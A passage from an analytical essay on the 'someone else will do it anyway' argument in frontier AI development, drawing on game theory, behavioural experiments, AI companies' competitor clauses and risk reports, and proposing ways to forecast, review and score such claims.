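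When a harm is large, even a small chance of preventing it matters. If a company is 95% sure that a rival would cause the same thousand deaths, holding back still prevents 50 deaths on average. So "someone else will almost certainly do it" doesn't support "it makes no difference" unless the harm is small. Delay also matters, for the reasons Patel gave about Mythos.

### The case for going ahead

A consequentialist, who judges acts only by their results, can answer most of this. If someone else would immediately take the job and do the same work, a scientist who turns it down loses a salary that could probably have done some good. The people whom the work will harm are no better off, and they have no reason to care who does it. If we tell the scientist to refuse anyway, we seem to be putting the scientist's moral purity above anyone's welfare.

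The argument is stronger if the replacement would be worse. Refusing then leaves the victims worse off, and someone who refuses in order to avoid complicity is asking other people to bear the extra harm. Boris Johnson, then Britain's Foreign Secretary, used this version in October 2016 to defend arms sales to Saudi Arabia. Falk and colleagues cite a 1975 discussion by the philosopher Jonathan Glover for this version, and warn that in practice it may often be a mere excuse.

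The philosopher Joe Carlsmith left a grant-making organisation in November 2025 to help write Claude's constitution. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he says he thinks the technology Anthropic is building has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, and that no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He doesn't think medical or economic benefits could justify the risk at present. The only viable justification he sees for trying to build superintelligence is that someone else might build it instead. He adds that this argument is easy to misuse, for example by saying that others will build it anyway and "I want to be part of the action".

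He defends Anthropic by comparing the AI industry with and without the company, and he feels worse about the industry without it. A leading developer can study dangerous behaviour in the newest models, publish what it finds, set an example for other companies and argue for regulation with some authority. He weighs these benefits against the company's part in speeding up AI and intensifying the race, and concludes, without much confidence, that the good outweighs the bad. He also notices a problem with the comparison. If Anthropic didn't exist, its staff would be doing something else, and there might have been more safety researchers at Google, in universities or in government.

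Carlsmith treats his own job as a separate question. Someone who joins an organisation should expect, as a first guess, to strengthen whatever it already does, so joining a harmful organisation will usually do harm. But a particular job can have the opposite effect, and he thinks some people do good at companies he considers worse than Anthropic. He accepts that even a job with good results might be wrong for other reasons, but he has a fairly strong intuition that it isn't wrong for the people he has in mind.

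One reader commented that Carlsmith's essay reads like a full justification for not taking the job, and complained that he had ignored an obvious alternative, working for an international treaty that would restrain Anthropic and all its competitors. Another replied that Carlsmith weighs the objections differently. The complaint about alternatives is more useful, because the replacement argument compares taking part with doing nothing, but a talented person who refuses can do other things, including trying to stop the replacement.

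In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) makes the same kind of case for the company. He argues that when many organisations can build powerful AI, the risk depends heavily on how they build it, including what safeguards they add and whether they will hold a model back when something looks wrong. This is a good argument for a developer that really is more careful, but every developer can believe that about itself. If five companies each enter the race because they trust themselves more than the other four, at most one of them can be right, and the public faces five racing companies. Commercial pressure can also make a company less careful after it has used its carefulness to justify entering. Carlsmith is wary of any story in which Anthropic does good at a crippling cost to its business, and he thinks a time may come when it should drop out of the race on its own. He wishes he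 were more confident that it would.

### When each would stop if the others did

Carlsmith points out that if the only good reason to build superintelligence is that others will, there is a clear solution in principle, which is to make sure nobody builds it until people know how to do so safely. If others really would build it anyway, that is then a reason to seek an agreement to wait. Whether such an agreement can hold depends on what each party would do if it knew the others had stopped.

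Suppose two companies can each continue or pause. The numbers below are invented and show how good each outcome is for each company. In the prisoner's dilemma, a company does best by continuing while its rival pauses. In the assurance game, it does best if both pause.

| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 3 each | 4 each |
| We continue, the rival pauses | 4 for us, 1 for the rival | 3 for us, 1 for the rival |
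| We pause, the rival continues | 1 for us, 4 for the rival | 1 for us, 3 for the rival |
| Both continue | 2 each | 2 each |

In both games, a company that expects its rival to continue should continue too, because it then gets 2 instead of 1. Each company can then correctly say that the other "would do it anyway", but they end up with 2 each when they could have had 3 or 4.

In the dilemma, continuing is always one point better, whatever the rival does, so companies won't keep a promise to pause without penalties. In the assurance game, each company needs only enough confidence that the other will pause. If p is the probability that the rival pauses, the expected payoff is 4p + (1 − p) from pausing and 3p + 2(1 − p) from continuing, so pausing is better when p is above one half. Inspections that raise p from 40% to 60% would change the decision without penalties.

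Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) used the first description, but several AI leaders have described their own position as closer to the second. In June 2026 Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause for a while if its leading competitors did the same and it could check that they had, in a statement quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the company thought a meaningful pause would need several well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, each able to check on the others. It wouldn't pause alone because that would change who was in the lead without starting the wider deliberation it wanted, according to Quartz's summary (2026). OpenAI said that week that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must decide the rules, according to The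 Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

By late July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement in which they asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI down if that became necessary. Fortune (2026) lists Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, went further and said that people had to coordinate to slow the race if they were to survive.

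In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for developers to slow down without waiting for proof that it was necessary. The essay still makes a replacement claim, that not building AI either deprives people of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed Amodei's position within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. The essay was a change of emphasis for Amodei. In January, Mowshowitz's *On The Adolescence of Technology* had criticised him for affirming the race on the grounds that others would go ahead regardless.

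An agreement among these four would not bind China. Amodei accepts this and says democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies are ahead, because otherwise Chinese projects that hadn't slowed would overtake them. The measured lags would allow a delay of some months. Carlsmith has a similar reservation about treating the race as a dilemma that everyone should cooperate to avoid, because some developers say they will go ahead whatever anyone else does, and setting an example won't influence them. But even if one party would never stop, the others can still agree to give up some of their lead over it, and they have a reason to find out whether it means what it says.

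Critics doubted that the companies' call for a slowdown was sincere. David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily, and said that if they didn't, people would know the call was a bid for regulation that suited them. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya thought Amodei was making a case for concentrating power in Anthropic. Sacks's dare is a poor test because a company can sincerely offer to stop if others stop and still refuse to go first. A better test is whether it takes the steps it can easily take alone and accepts terms that would bind it later. Anthropic did take one such step. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that it promised to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, whatever its competitors did, and that Altman then said OpenAI would give outside evaluators access too. This is a small example of one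 company's restraint making another's more likely, contrary to the replacement argument.

Anthropic's policy chief also asked for a national law that would let the government block unsafe models. Such a law would help in either game, because it would make each company more confident that its American rivals will comply, and it would punish a company that preferred to continue alone.

### Experiments on the excuse

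Economists have tested whether people behave worse when they think someone else would do the harm anyway. Falk and colleagues offered 252 people, mostly students, a choice between receiving €10 and saving the life of a healthy mouse. The mice were surplus research animals that a laboratory would otherwise have gassed, but participants learned this only afterwards.

Of these people, 124 decided alone about one mouse each, and anyone who refused the money saved that mouse. The other 128 decided in groups of eight, without knowing what the rest of the group had chosen. Anyone in a group who chose to kill got €10, and if even one person did so, all eight mice died. Significantly more people chose to kill in the groups, although a person whose choice was decisive would have killed eight mice instead of one. At least one person in every group chose to kill, so all the groups' mice died.

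That last result reflects the rule more than the people. In an earlier experiment with the same choice, 45.9% of people who decided alone took the money. If members of a group had been just as willing, the chance that all eight would refuse was 0.541^8, or about 0.7%. One willing person was enough, so nearly every group would have lost its mice even if being in a group had made nobody more willing to take the money. The same arithmetic applies to a dangerous AI model that any one of eight developers could release.

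It also gives an innocent explanation for some of the extra killing. On the same assumption, there was about a 1.4% chance that the seven others would all refuse, which was the only case in which one person's refusal would save the mice. Refusing would therefore save 0.11 mice on average. Someone who decided alone could save a mouse by giving up €10, but a group member had to give up about €92 per mouse saved, on average. A person who values a mouse at €50 would refuse the money when alone and take it in the group, without any change in values. Falk and colleagues recognise this and describe the group as raising the expected cost of acting morally. The experiment therefore shows that people respond to being replaceable, but it can't show by itself that they are making excuses.

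Participants who thought they were less likely to be decisive were more likely to kill. The researchers asked about this only after people had chosen, so some may have adjusted their answers to feel better. In a second experiment, people chose between €10 for themselves and €15 for children with cancer, and they were again more selfish in groups. This time the researchers also asked uninvolved spectators to predict what others would do, and the spectators' beliefs were very similar to the participants'. When people repeated the choice, those in groups became more selfish, but those deciding alone did not on average. When people chose one after another, almost nobody gave up the money after learning that someone before them had already taken it.

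In *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman (2024) had participants buy and sell in a laboratory market where each trade cancelled a donation for measles vaccines. In one version, each person could trade a single unit, and a second version scaled everything up to three units per person. In both, a trader who held back could reduce the total amount of trade. In a third version, any trader could serve the entire market, so if one person abstained, another could trade more.

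Some trades earned almost nothing and did comparatively large harm. In the single-unit market, 16% of participants attempted these trades, and 32% did in the scaled-up market. When anyone could serve the whole market, 83% did, and total trade was not significantly different from what completely selfish people would have produced.

A market like this could also look selfish because a few unscrupulous people do most of the trading. Ziegler and colleagues tested this by limiting some markets to people whose earlier choices put them near the middle of the moral range, and they told them so. Trade was just as selfish. In other sessions, they changed participants' beliefs by selectively revealing what had happened in earlier markets. Participants who were led to believe that more people traded also traded more themselves. This is better evidence that beliefs affect choices than the correlation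 in the mouse experiment, though some participants may have been following the crowd instead of reasoning that they were replaceable.

Participants rated trading as slightly less inappropriate in markets than in individual decisions, but about equally inappropriate in all three markets. If they had accepted that an act is permissible when it makes no difference to the harm, they should have judged trading more leniently where anyone could replace them. They still thought trading was wrong but did it anyway, even when refusing would have cost them very little.

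### Telling people the excuse

In *Excuse My Behavior*, Danzer and Holzmann (2025) kept the situation the same and varied only what they told people. Their draft analyses 2,369 respondents from a representative sample of the German population. Each chose between a cheap product and a greener, more expensive one. For example, they could travel from Munich to Paris on an €85 flight that emits 180 kilograms of carbon dioxide or a €110 train that emits 24. For a random fifth of respondents, one choice had real consequences. Those who had picked the cheap product got the price difference in cash. For the others, the researchers paid a charity to cut emissions by the amount the greener product would have saved.

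One group saw no extra text, and a second saw neutral facts, such as that tickets were still available. The third and fourth groups saw these facts plus an excuse, which said that the flight would take place anyway. The third group's version, the replacement excuse, added that someone else might take the seat, and the fourth group's, the waste excuse, added that the seat might stay empty. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often each group chose the cheap product than the group with no extra text.

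| Cheap choice | Replacement excuse | Waste excuse |
|---|---|---|
| Flight | +5.5 | +12.1 |
| Ordinary cotton shirt | +5.4 (weak evidence) | +11.5 |
| Apples from New Zealand | No significant effect | +7.9 |

The neutral facts alone had no significant effect. Overall, 35% of respondents chose the flight, so the replacement excuse had a noticeable effect but did not change most people's choices.

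The two excuses contradict each other about whether anyone else will take the seat, yet both made people more selfish. Both imply that the flight will leave regardless. The waste excuse may work better because it adds a reason to fly, whereas the replacement excuse only removes a reason not to. Neither excuse was true of the consequences in the experiment. If a respondent chose the flight and the computer selected that choice, the charity lost its payment, and no other participant could make up for it. So people can respond to the replacement excuse even where nobody would replace them, although some may have been thinking about the imaginary trip rather than the charity. Danzer and Holzmann add that both excuses ignore how lower demand would reduce harmful production in the long run.

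These results are preliminary. Supporters of the AfD, a party that opposes climate policies, made up 26% of the group that read the replacement excuse and 20% of the group that read no text. The estimates adjust for this imbalance.

### Why the results differ

Bartling and Özdemir (2017), in the working paper *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. The abstract reports "a clear pattern" in which people didn't use the replacement excuse if a social norm classed the selfish act as immoral, but were more inclined to be selfish when no such norm existed. The journal version, Bartling and Özdemir (2023), reports a series of experiments, and its abstract is much more cautious, describing the data only as "consistent with the possibility" that a clear norm can limit the excuse. Anyone who cites the study as proof that norms defeat the excuse is relying on the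 2017 wording, which Bartling and Özdemir later dropped.

Ziegler and colleagues' market is hard to reconcile with the stronger wording, because their participants did have a norm. When they asked 1,022 people about taking €1 instead of giving €1.50 to the vaccine charity, 82% called it inappropriate. Both results could still hold if a norm restrains someone who faces a single tempting choice but fails in a busy market where that person watches others trade round after round. Replacement was also more complete in Ziegler and colleagues' market, where any other trader could take over everything a participant gave up.

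Researchers have mistaken an effect of repetition for an effect of markets before. An influential 2013 experiment found that 75.9% of people in a market would accept a mouse's death for €10 or less, against 45.9% of people deciding alone, and many readers concluded that markets erode morals. But the market ran for ten rounds, while people deciding alone chose only once. In *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020) varied repetition and market interaction separately, using cash and donations for leprosy surgery, and found that repetition explained the difference. One reason may be that the scoring counted each person's least moral choice in ten rounds, so more rounds gave people more chances to make an immoral one. Ziegler and colleagues allowed for this by having people repeat the individual decisions as often as the market ones, which makes their result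 more credible.

Danzer and Holzmann probably found smaller effects because a sentence on a screen is a much weaker treatment than a market where others visibly can and do step in. They also found that excuses can change the norm itself. People who read the replacement excuse rated the ordinary shirt and the imported apples as more socially acceptable, but not the flight, the choice that the excuse affected most clearly.

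### From students and shoppers to companies and governments

These experiments cannot show how often AI companies use the argument as an excuse. The participants risked a few euros, while a company may have billions at stake and a government may fear for its security. The participants also mostly decided quickly and anonymously, while a company has lawyers, directors and safety staff who can object, and months to find out what its rivals are doing. A company can therefore check the claim far better than a participant could, but it also has far more reason to want the claim to be true.

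The most important difference is that the students in each group of eight couldn't talk to each other. If they had been able to meet beforehand and agree to refuse, with some way to enforce the agreement, many more mice might have lived. Chief executives and presidents can meet, publish their terms and let inspectors in, so they are less justified than the students in treating the others' choices as fixed.

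The finding most likely to carry over to AI is that people can do what they consider wrong when they think others would do it anyway. Fastow's account of Enron suggests that company leaders do reason this way. If the same thing happens in AI, people could sincerely sign a public statement that everyone should slow down and still carry on at full speed. Ziegler and colleagues argue that a market in which people break their own norms is a stronger candidate for regulation than one in which the norms have changed. Traders who break their own norms already agree with the rule but lack confidence that it would bind everyone else.

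## How to check a claim before and after the decision

Some AI developers have written a version of the replacement argument into their safety policies, which set out the safeguards a company will add as its models become more dangerous. A competitor clause lets the company relax a safeguard because of what its rivals do, and a good clause also states what the company has to show before doing so. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published safety policies, including Google DeepMind, Meta and Nvidia. OpenAI and Anthropic take opposite positions on who has to prove what.

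### Competitor clauses

OpenAI's clause, which dates from April 2025, lets the company adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* sets four conditions for doing so. OpenAI would rigorously confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, assess that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "more protective", presumably than the other developer's.

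Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause at the time. But the clause is stricter than the usual argument in that it applies only after a rival has released something, not when a release is merely forecast. The third condition is hardest to meet for harms that add up, such as automated fraud, because a second model without safeguards could make them much worse.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) promised that the company would not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The original 2023 policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. One executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic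 eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its word.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July, separates measures the company plans to take regardless of its rivals from stricter ones that it recommends to the whole industry but won't promise to follow alone. Anthropic reasons that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace. It says this situation "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for. So Anthropic loosened its promises because of a forecast, without giving a date or probability that anyone could check.

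Anthropic does promise to delay its most capable models in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, it will wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make the same argument about catastrophic risk, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise applies if even one careless competitor is close behind.

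OpenAI's clause keeps the normal safeguards in place until the company confirms that a rival has acted. Anthropic's promise to delay applies only once the company has evidence that its rivals are far behind or careful. So if nobody knows what the rivals are doing, OpenAI's safeguards still apply, but Anthropic's promise to delay does not. Neither company has much reason to look for evidence that would restrict it, so someone else should help to look.

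Anthropic may soon have to apply its clause. The promises cover models that cross its threshold for automated AI research, which includes a doubling of the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 the company told investors it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. If one of those models is close, Anthropic will have to decide whether any competitor is close too. American developers have recently caught up with each other within weeks, so Anthropic would probably struggle to find clear evidence that it was far ahead.

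The table compares the conditions for using rivals' behaviour as a reason to go ahead. Anthropic's conditions apply when it judges that the risk from the whole industry is high and argues that its own models add relatively little to that risk.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence about the rival | Confirmation that the risks have changed since the rival's release | A comparison of rivals' present and future capabilities and safeguards with its own |
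| Public notice | A public acknowledgement | An explanation in a published risk report, with redactions |
| Limit on added risk | No meaningful increase in the overall risk of severe harm | No fixed limit, but an explanation of why the benefits justify the risks |
| Review | Recommendations from a group of OpenAI's own leaders | Approval by the board and a separate trust if the argument plays a major role, and outside review in some cases |

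The group of leaders is the Safety Advisory Group, which oversees OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to consist of people with no financial interest in the company, and it will choose most of the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). That makes it a better judge of a self-serving argument than the chief executive. But its independence is limited because the founders and employees together can overrule it, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

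Google DeepMind last revised its policy in April 2026. A review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the changes but found that the company still relies on its own judgement and has limited accountability to outsiders.

OpenAI's promise to acknowledge any adjustment should let outsiders count how often it uses the clause. Anthropic's rules allow it to be more cautious than they require, and on 30 November it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause lets others write down what they expect rivals to do and check later whether they were right. It won't show whether Anthropic was right about what would happen if one developer stopped, because a company can keep training models while it pauses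 releases.

### A procedure

A company, regulator or journalist can check a replacement claim in seven steps:

1. Write down who will act, by what date, in what quantity, at what quality and with what safeguards.
2. Give the claim a probability.
3. Gather the kind of evidence that bears on that claim.
4. Search for evidence against it.
5. Ask someone with no stake in the answer to review the case.
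6. Publish as much as possible before acting.
7. Score the claim when the date arrives.

For Anthropic's pause, a claim that passes the first step might be "By 31 May 2027, OpenAI, Google or xAI will offer the public a model that has safeguards no stronger than ours and scores at least as well as our withheld model on three named private tests." Anthropic could give the withheld model's scores to an outsider for safekeeping. Otherwise outsiders can't tell when a rival has caught up, as happened with OpenAI's shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

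The second step needs two probabilities, one for what the rival will do if the company holds back and one for what it will do if the company goes ahead. A developer might put the chance of a rival release by May at 60% if it holds back and 80% if it goes ahead. It would then be admitting that its own release makes a rival release by May more likely. People who say "someone else will do it anyway" usually assume that the two probabilities are the same.

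Different claims need different evidence, and a reviewer should decide what would count against a claim before looking at the data.

| Claim | Most useful evidence | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A rival will release a similar model | Private tests of its latest models, the date it began training | Much worse scores on private tests than on public ones |
| A rival will supply the chips | Its supply of processor dies and memory, spare factory capacity | Long waits and rising prices for its existing chips |
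| The customer will go elsewhere | How long similar customers took to switch | Dependence on the supplier's maintenance or software |
| A rival government will press on | Sites, tests and orders that someone has observed | A thorough search that finds nothing |
| Someone else will take the job | The number and quality of other applicants | A long vacancy, or a hire from a team doing the same work |

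The fourth step works best when it is assigned to one person, who should get credit for finding a serious problem. That person should ask what they would expect to see if the rival weren't coming. American missile analysts in 1960 would have benefited from asking how many launch sites they should already have found if the Soviet force was as large as they feared.

Anthropic's policy has a good description of a suitable reviewer for the fifth step. The reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the people doing the work can't have a close personal relationship with anyone there. Reviewers must also know how tests of AI can mislead and have reasons to be candid, so a firm whose income comes entirely from contracts with AI companies wouldn't qualify. One weakness is that Anthropic selects the reviewers itself, although the trust has to approve them.

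### Scoring a claim

The Brier score is a common way to score a forecast. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast that the rival will act scores 0.09 if it does and 0.49 if it doesn't, while a 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way.

Suppose an official makes ten replacement claims, each with 95% probability, and is right about seven. The official's average Brier score is 0.27, which is worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. A colleague who said 70% each time would have averaged 0.21. Being right seven times out of ten doesn't support the near-certainty with which people tend to make this argument. We can learn very little about a forecaster from a single forecast, so companies and ministries need to keep a list of their forecasts.

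The claim is easy to check if the company holds back, because everyone can see whether the rival acted. If the company goes ahead, its release may help the rival, so a match six months later is only weak support for the claim. If the rival still hasn't matched the model after a year, even with any help from the release, that is fairly strong evidence that it wouldn't have done so within six months on its own. This doesn't apply if the rival gave up because the first company had already won the customers.

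The company can reduce this problem by also forecasting things its decision can't affect. For example, it could estimate the probability that Google has already begun training a model of this size. The answer is already fixed on the day the company decides, and a court case or technical report may later reveal it.

### A worked example

Suppose that releasing a model would cause the same amount of harm every month for 24 months. If the developer holds back, there is a 70% chance that a rival releases the same thing after six months, and a 30% chance that nobody does within the 24 months. In the first case, holding back avoids six months of harm. In the second it avoids all 24. On average it avoids

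0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 24 = 4.2 + 7.2 = 11.4 months

which is 47.5% of the harm. The developer is right that a rival will probably do it, but holding back would still prevent nearly half the harm. Most of the benefit, 7.2 of the 11.4 months, comes from the less likely case in which no rival appears.

The next table changes only the probability that the rival acts.

| Chance that the rival acts at month 6 | Months of harm avoided | Share of the harm |
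|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15 | 62.5% |
| 70% | 11.4 | 47.5% |
| 90% | 7.8 | 32.5% |
| 100% | 6 | 25% |

Each extra ten points of probability removes 1.8 months from the total, while each extra month of lag, with the probability at 70%, adds only 0.7 months. In this example, a reviewer with limited time should therefore spend more of it checking whether the rival will act than exactly when.

The example assumes that the rival's later release adds no harm if the developer has already released its model. If the two models' harms add up instead, and the rival would release at month 6 either way, holding back avoids all 24 months of harm from the developer's model.

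The timing of the harm also matters. If a release is dangerous only during the next six months, while defenders are still fixing their software, holding back avoids all of the harm even if the rival releases on schedule. If any release causes a burst of harm soon afterwards, no matter who makes it or when, holding back avoids only 30% of the harm and postpones the rest.

The calculation leaves out the good the developer's model would do, but the rival's model would do the same good. On the assumptions in the table, holding back spares the public 11.4 months of harm and deprives it of 11.4 months of benefits. If the model would do more harm than good, releasing it is still worse for the public at every probability in the table. Replacement makes the loss smaller, but it can't justify the release unless the rival's version would be worse. Here the rival's version would have to do more than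 1.9 times as much harm per month, because it would be out for an average of 12.6 months instead of 24. A company that says it has to release first to keep out a careless rival should be able to defend an estimate that high.

### What companies tell investors

A company that wants permission to sell something has a reason to say that others could easily replace it, but when it sells shares it has a reason to say the opposite. Anyone can easily compare the two accounts using public documents. Investors can sue over a seriously misleading filing, so a company's lawyers usually check its filings more carefully than its interviews.

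Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026. About 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages describe threats to the company's business, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026). As Mowshowitz reads the filing, Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. He also takes it to mean that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will otherwise slow down only if the industry does.

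Anthropic passes the check on this point. It tells investors that strong competitors are close behind, and it gives the public the same reason for refusing to promise to pause alone.

Another of Anthropic's statements fits the claim less well. When the company let METR examine its data on how much AI was speeding up its research, it withheld parts of the evidence from the public, saying the redactions removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". If so, other developers don't have all of Anthropic's methods, and their speed depends partly on what Anthropic discloses. This doesn't contradict the claim that they will do it anyway, but it suggests they would do it later without Anthropic's help. A careful version of the claim would include that delay.

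Nvidia is an obvious company to check next, because Huang has described its products both as hard to replace and as something China can make for itself. American companies have to tell investors about their competition in their annual reports, so a regulator could ask Nvidia to explain any difference between what its report says and its case for exports.

A difference doesn't prove dishonesty. Companies list every threat they can think of in the risk section of a filing, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so a rival's appearance there doesn't mean management expects to lose to it. Two statements may also concern different products, countries or years. Nvidia could truthfully tell investors that it leads the world in chips for training and tell officials that a Chinese company can match the weak chip Nvidia wants to export. The reviewer should compare statements about the same product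 and period, and ask the company about any difference before drawing a conclusion.

A reader could easily misread Anthropic's own documents. On 9 November, Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest model, had not met the threshold for automated research. The next day, the company told investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner explains that both statements can be true because the first was about one model and the second was about where the company expected its research to go.

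Comparing successive versions of a filing can also reveal important admissions that the earlier versions lack. In October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its progress until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened. Eight days later it announced that it had met the threshold and removed a sentence saying that none of its current models exceeded it.

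### Evidence the public can't see

The best evidence about a rival is often secret. A company may learn from a customer, or a government from a spy, that a rival's model is nearly ready. Publishing such evidence could expose the source or help the rival, but if no outsider can examine it, a company or government could excuse any decision by claiming to have secret evidence.

METR's review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows what an outside reviewer can add. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that its progress had accelerated by "less than a factor of 2", which was the threshold. METR read the unredacted version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. Anthropic's wording was accurate, but readers of the public version couldn't tell whether the factor was 1.2 or just under 2. METR said publicly that the report understated the acceleration. It thought Anthropic might plausibly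 have crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't.

So a reviewer can tell the public something useful without publishing the underlying data. But METR couldn't pass on Anthropic's forecasts for future models, because Anthropic redacted them, and Anthropic based its November decision partly on what it expected from such models. Zinner concludes that readers know what Anthropic decided but can't judge the basis for it. A replacement claim has the same weakness because it is also a forecast, which is the part a company will most want to keep secret.

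Anthropic's policy asks outside reviewers to judge the redactions too. They report how much the company removed, whether its reasons are good, and whether any of the missing material affects their disagreements with the company. For a replacement claim, the reviewer should also state a probability. For example, a reviewer who has seen the evidence might put the chance at 40% where the company puts it at 90%. Publishing that estimate would greatly help the public judge the claim while revealing almost nothing about a rival's plans.

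Access to one company's files will not settle a claim about another company. Anthropic's data can show how fast Anthropic is moving, but Anthropic may know little more about OpenAI's progress than a journalist does. A reviewer with access to several developers could assess their progress directly and report, for example, that at least one other company will probably have a comparable model within six months. That finding could speed up the race, because a company that learns it is behind may hurry, so the reviewer might give it only to a regulator until the decision is made.

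### When the audit itself decides the matter

Companies can fairly object that a slow check has the same effect as a refusal. Anthropic asks outside reviewers to comment within 30 days of receiving a report, but some recent leads among American developers have been shorter than that. The foreign availability cases that American officials completed in the 1980s took an average of 16 months, and by then the market for a product could have changed completely.

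The objection is weaker than it looks when the company really is about to lose its lead. If a rival will release the same model in two weeks, a company that spends a month on review loses its chance to be first. The public gets the model's benefits and harms two weeks later than it would have without the review. By the company's own account, the review changes little besides that delay and which company gets the customers.

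In the 24-month example, a two-month review before release avoids two months of harm, about 8% of the total, whatever the review finds. A review done after release avoids none of it unless the company is willing to withdraw the model. Anthropic currently allows something close to this later kind of review. Its outside reviewers may receive a risk report up to a week after the board does, and their comments can arrive after the company has decided, though it hopes to change that order.

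Whoever commissions the review should set a deadline at the start and decide whether the company may go ahead if the reviewers miss it. That decision should depend mainly on whether the act can be undone. The company should wait if it plans to release a model for download or ship chips to a buyer, because it can't recall either one afterward. If the model will run only on the company's own servers, it might go ahead under close monitoring, since it can still switch the model off. Time the company spends withholding documents that the reviewers have asked for shouldn't count toward the deadline, since otherwise it could use up the review period by stalling.

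Much of the work can also happen before anyone needs the answer. Anthropic has to publish a risk report every three to six months, and independent groups frequently update their estimates of the lag between developers. A company could keep a forecast of when each rival would match its next model and have someone review it every quarter, so that a release decision would require only an update. Starting early matters because, as Anthropic told investors, much of the evidence about its pace comes from "lagging indicators". By the time benchmarks show that a developer has sped up, the research behind the results is already done.
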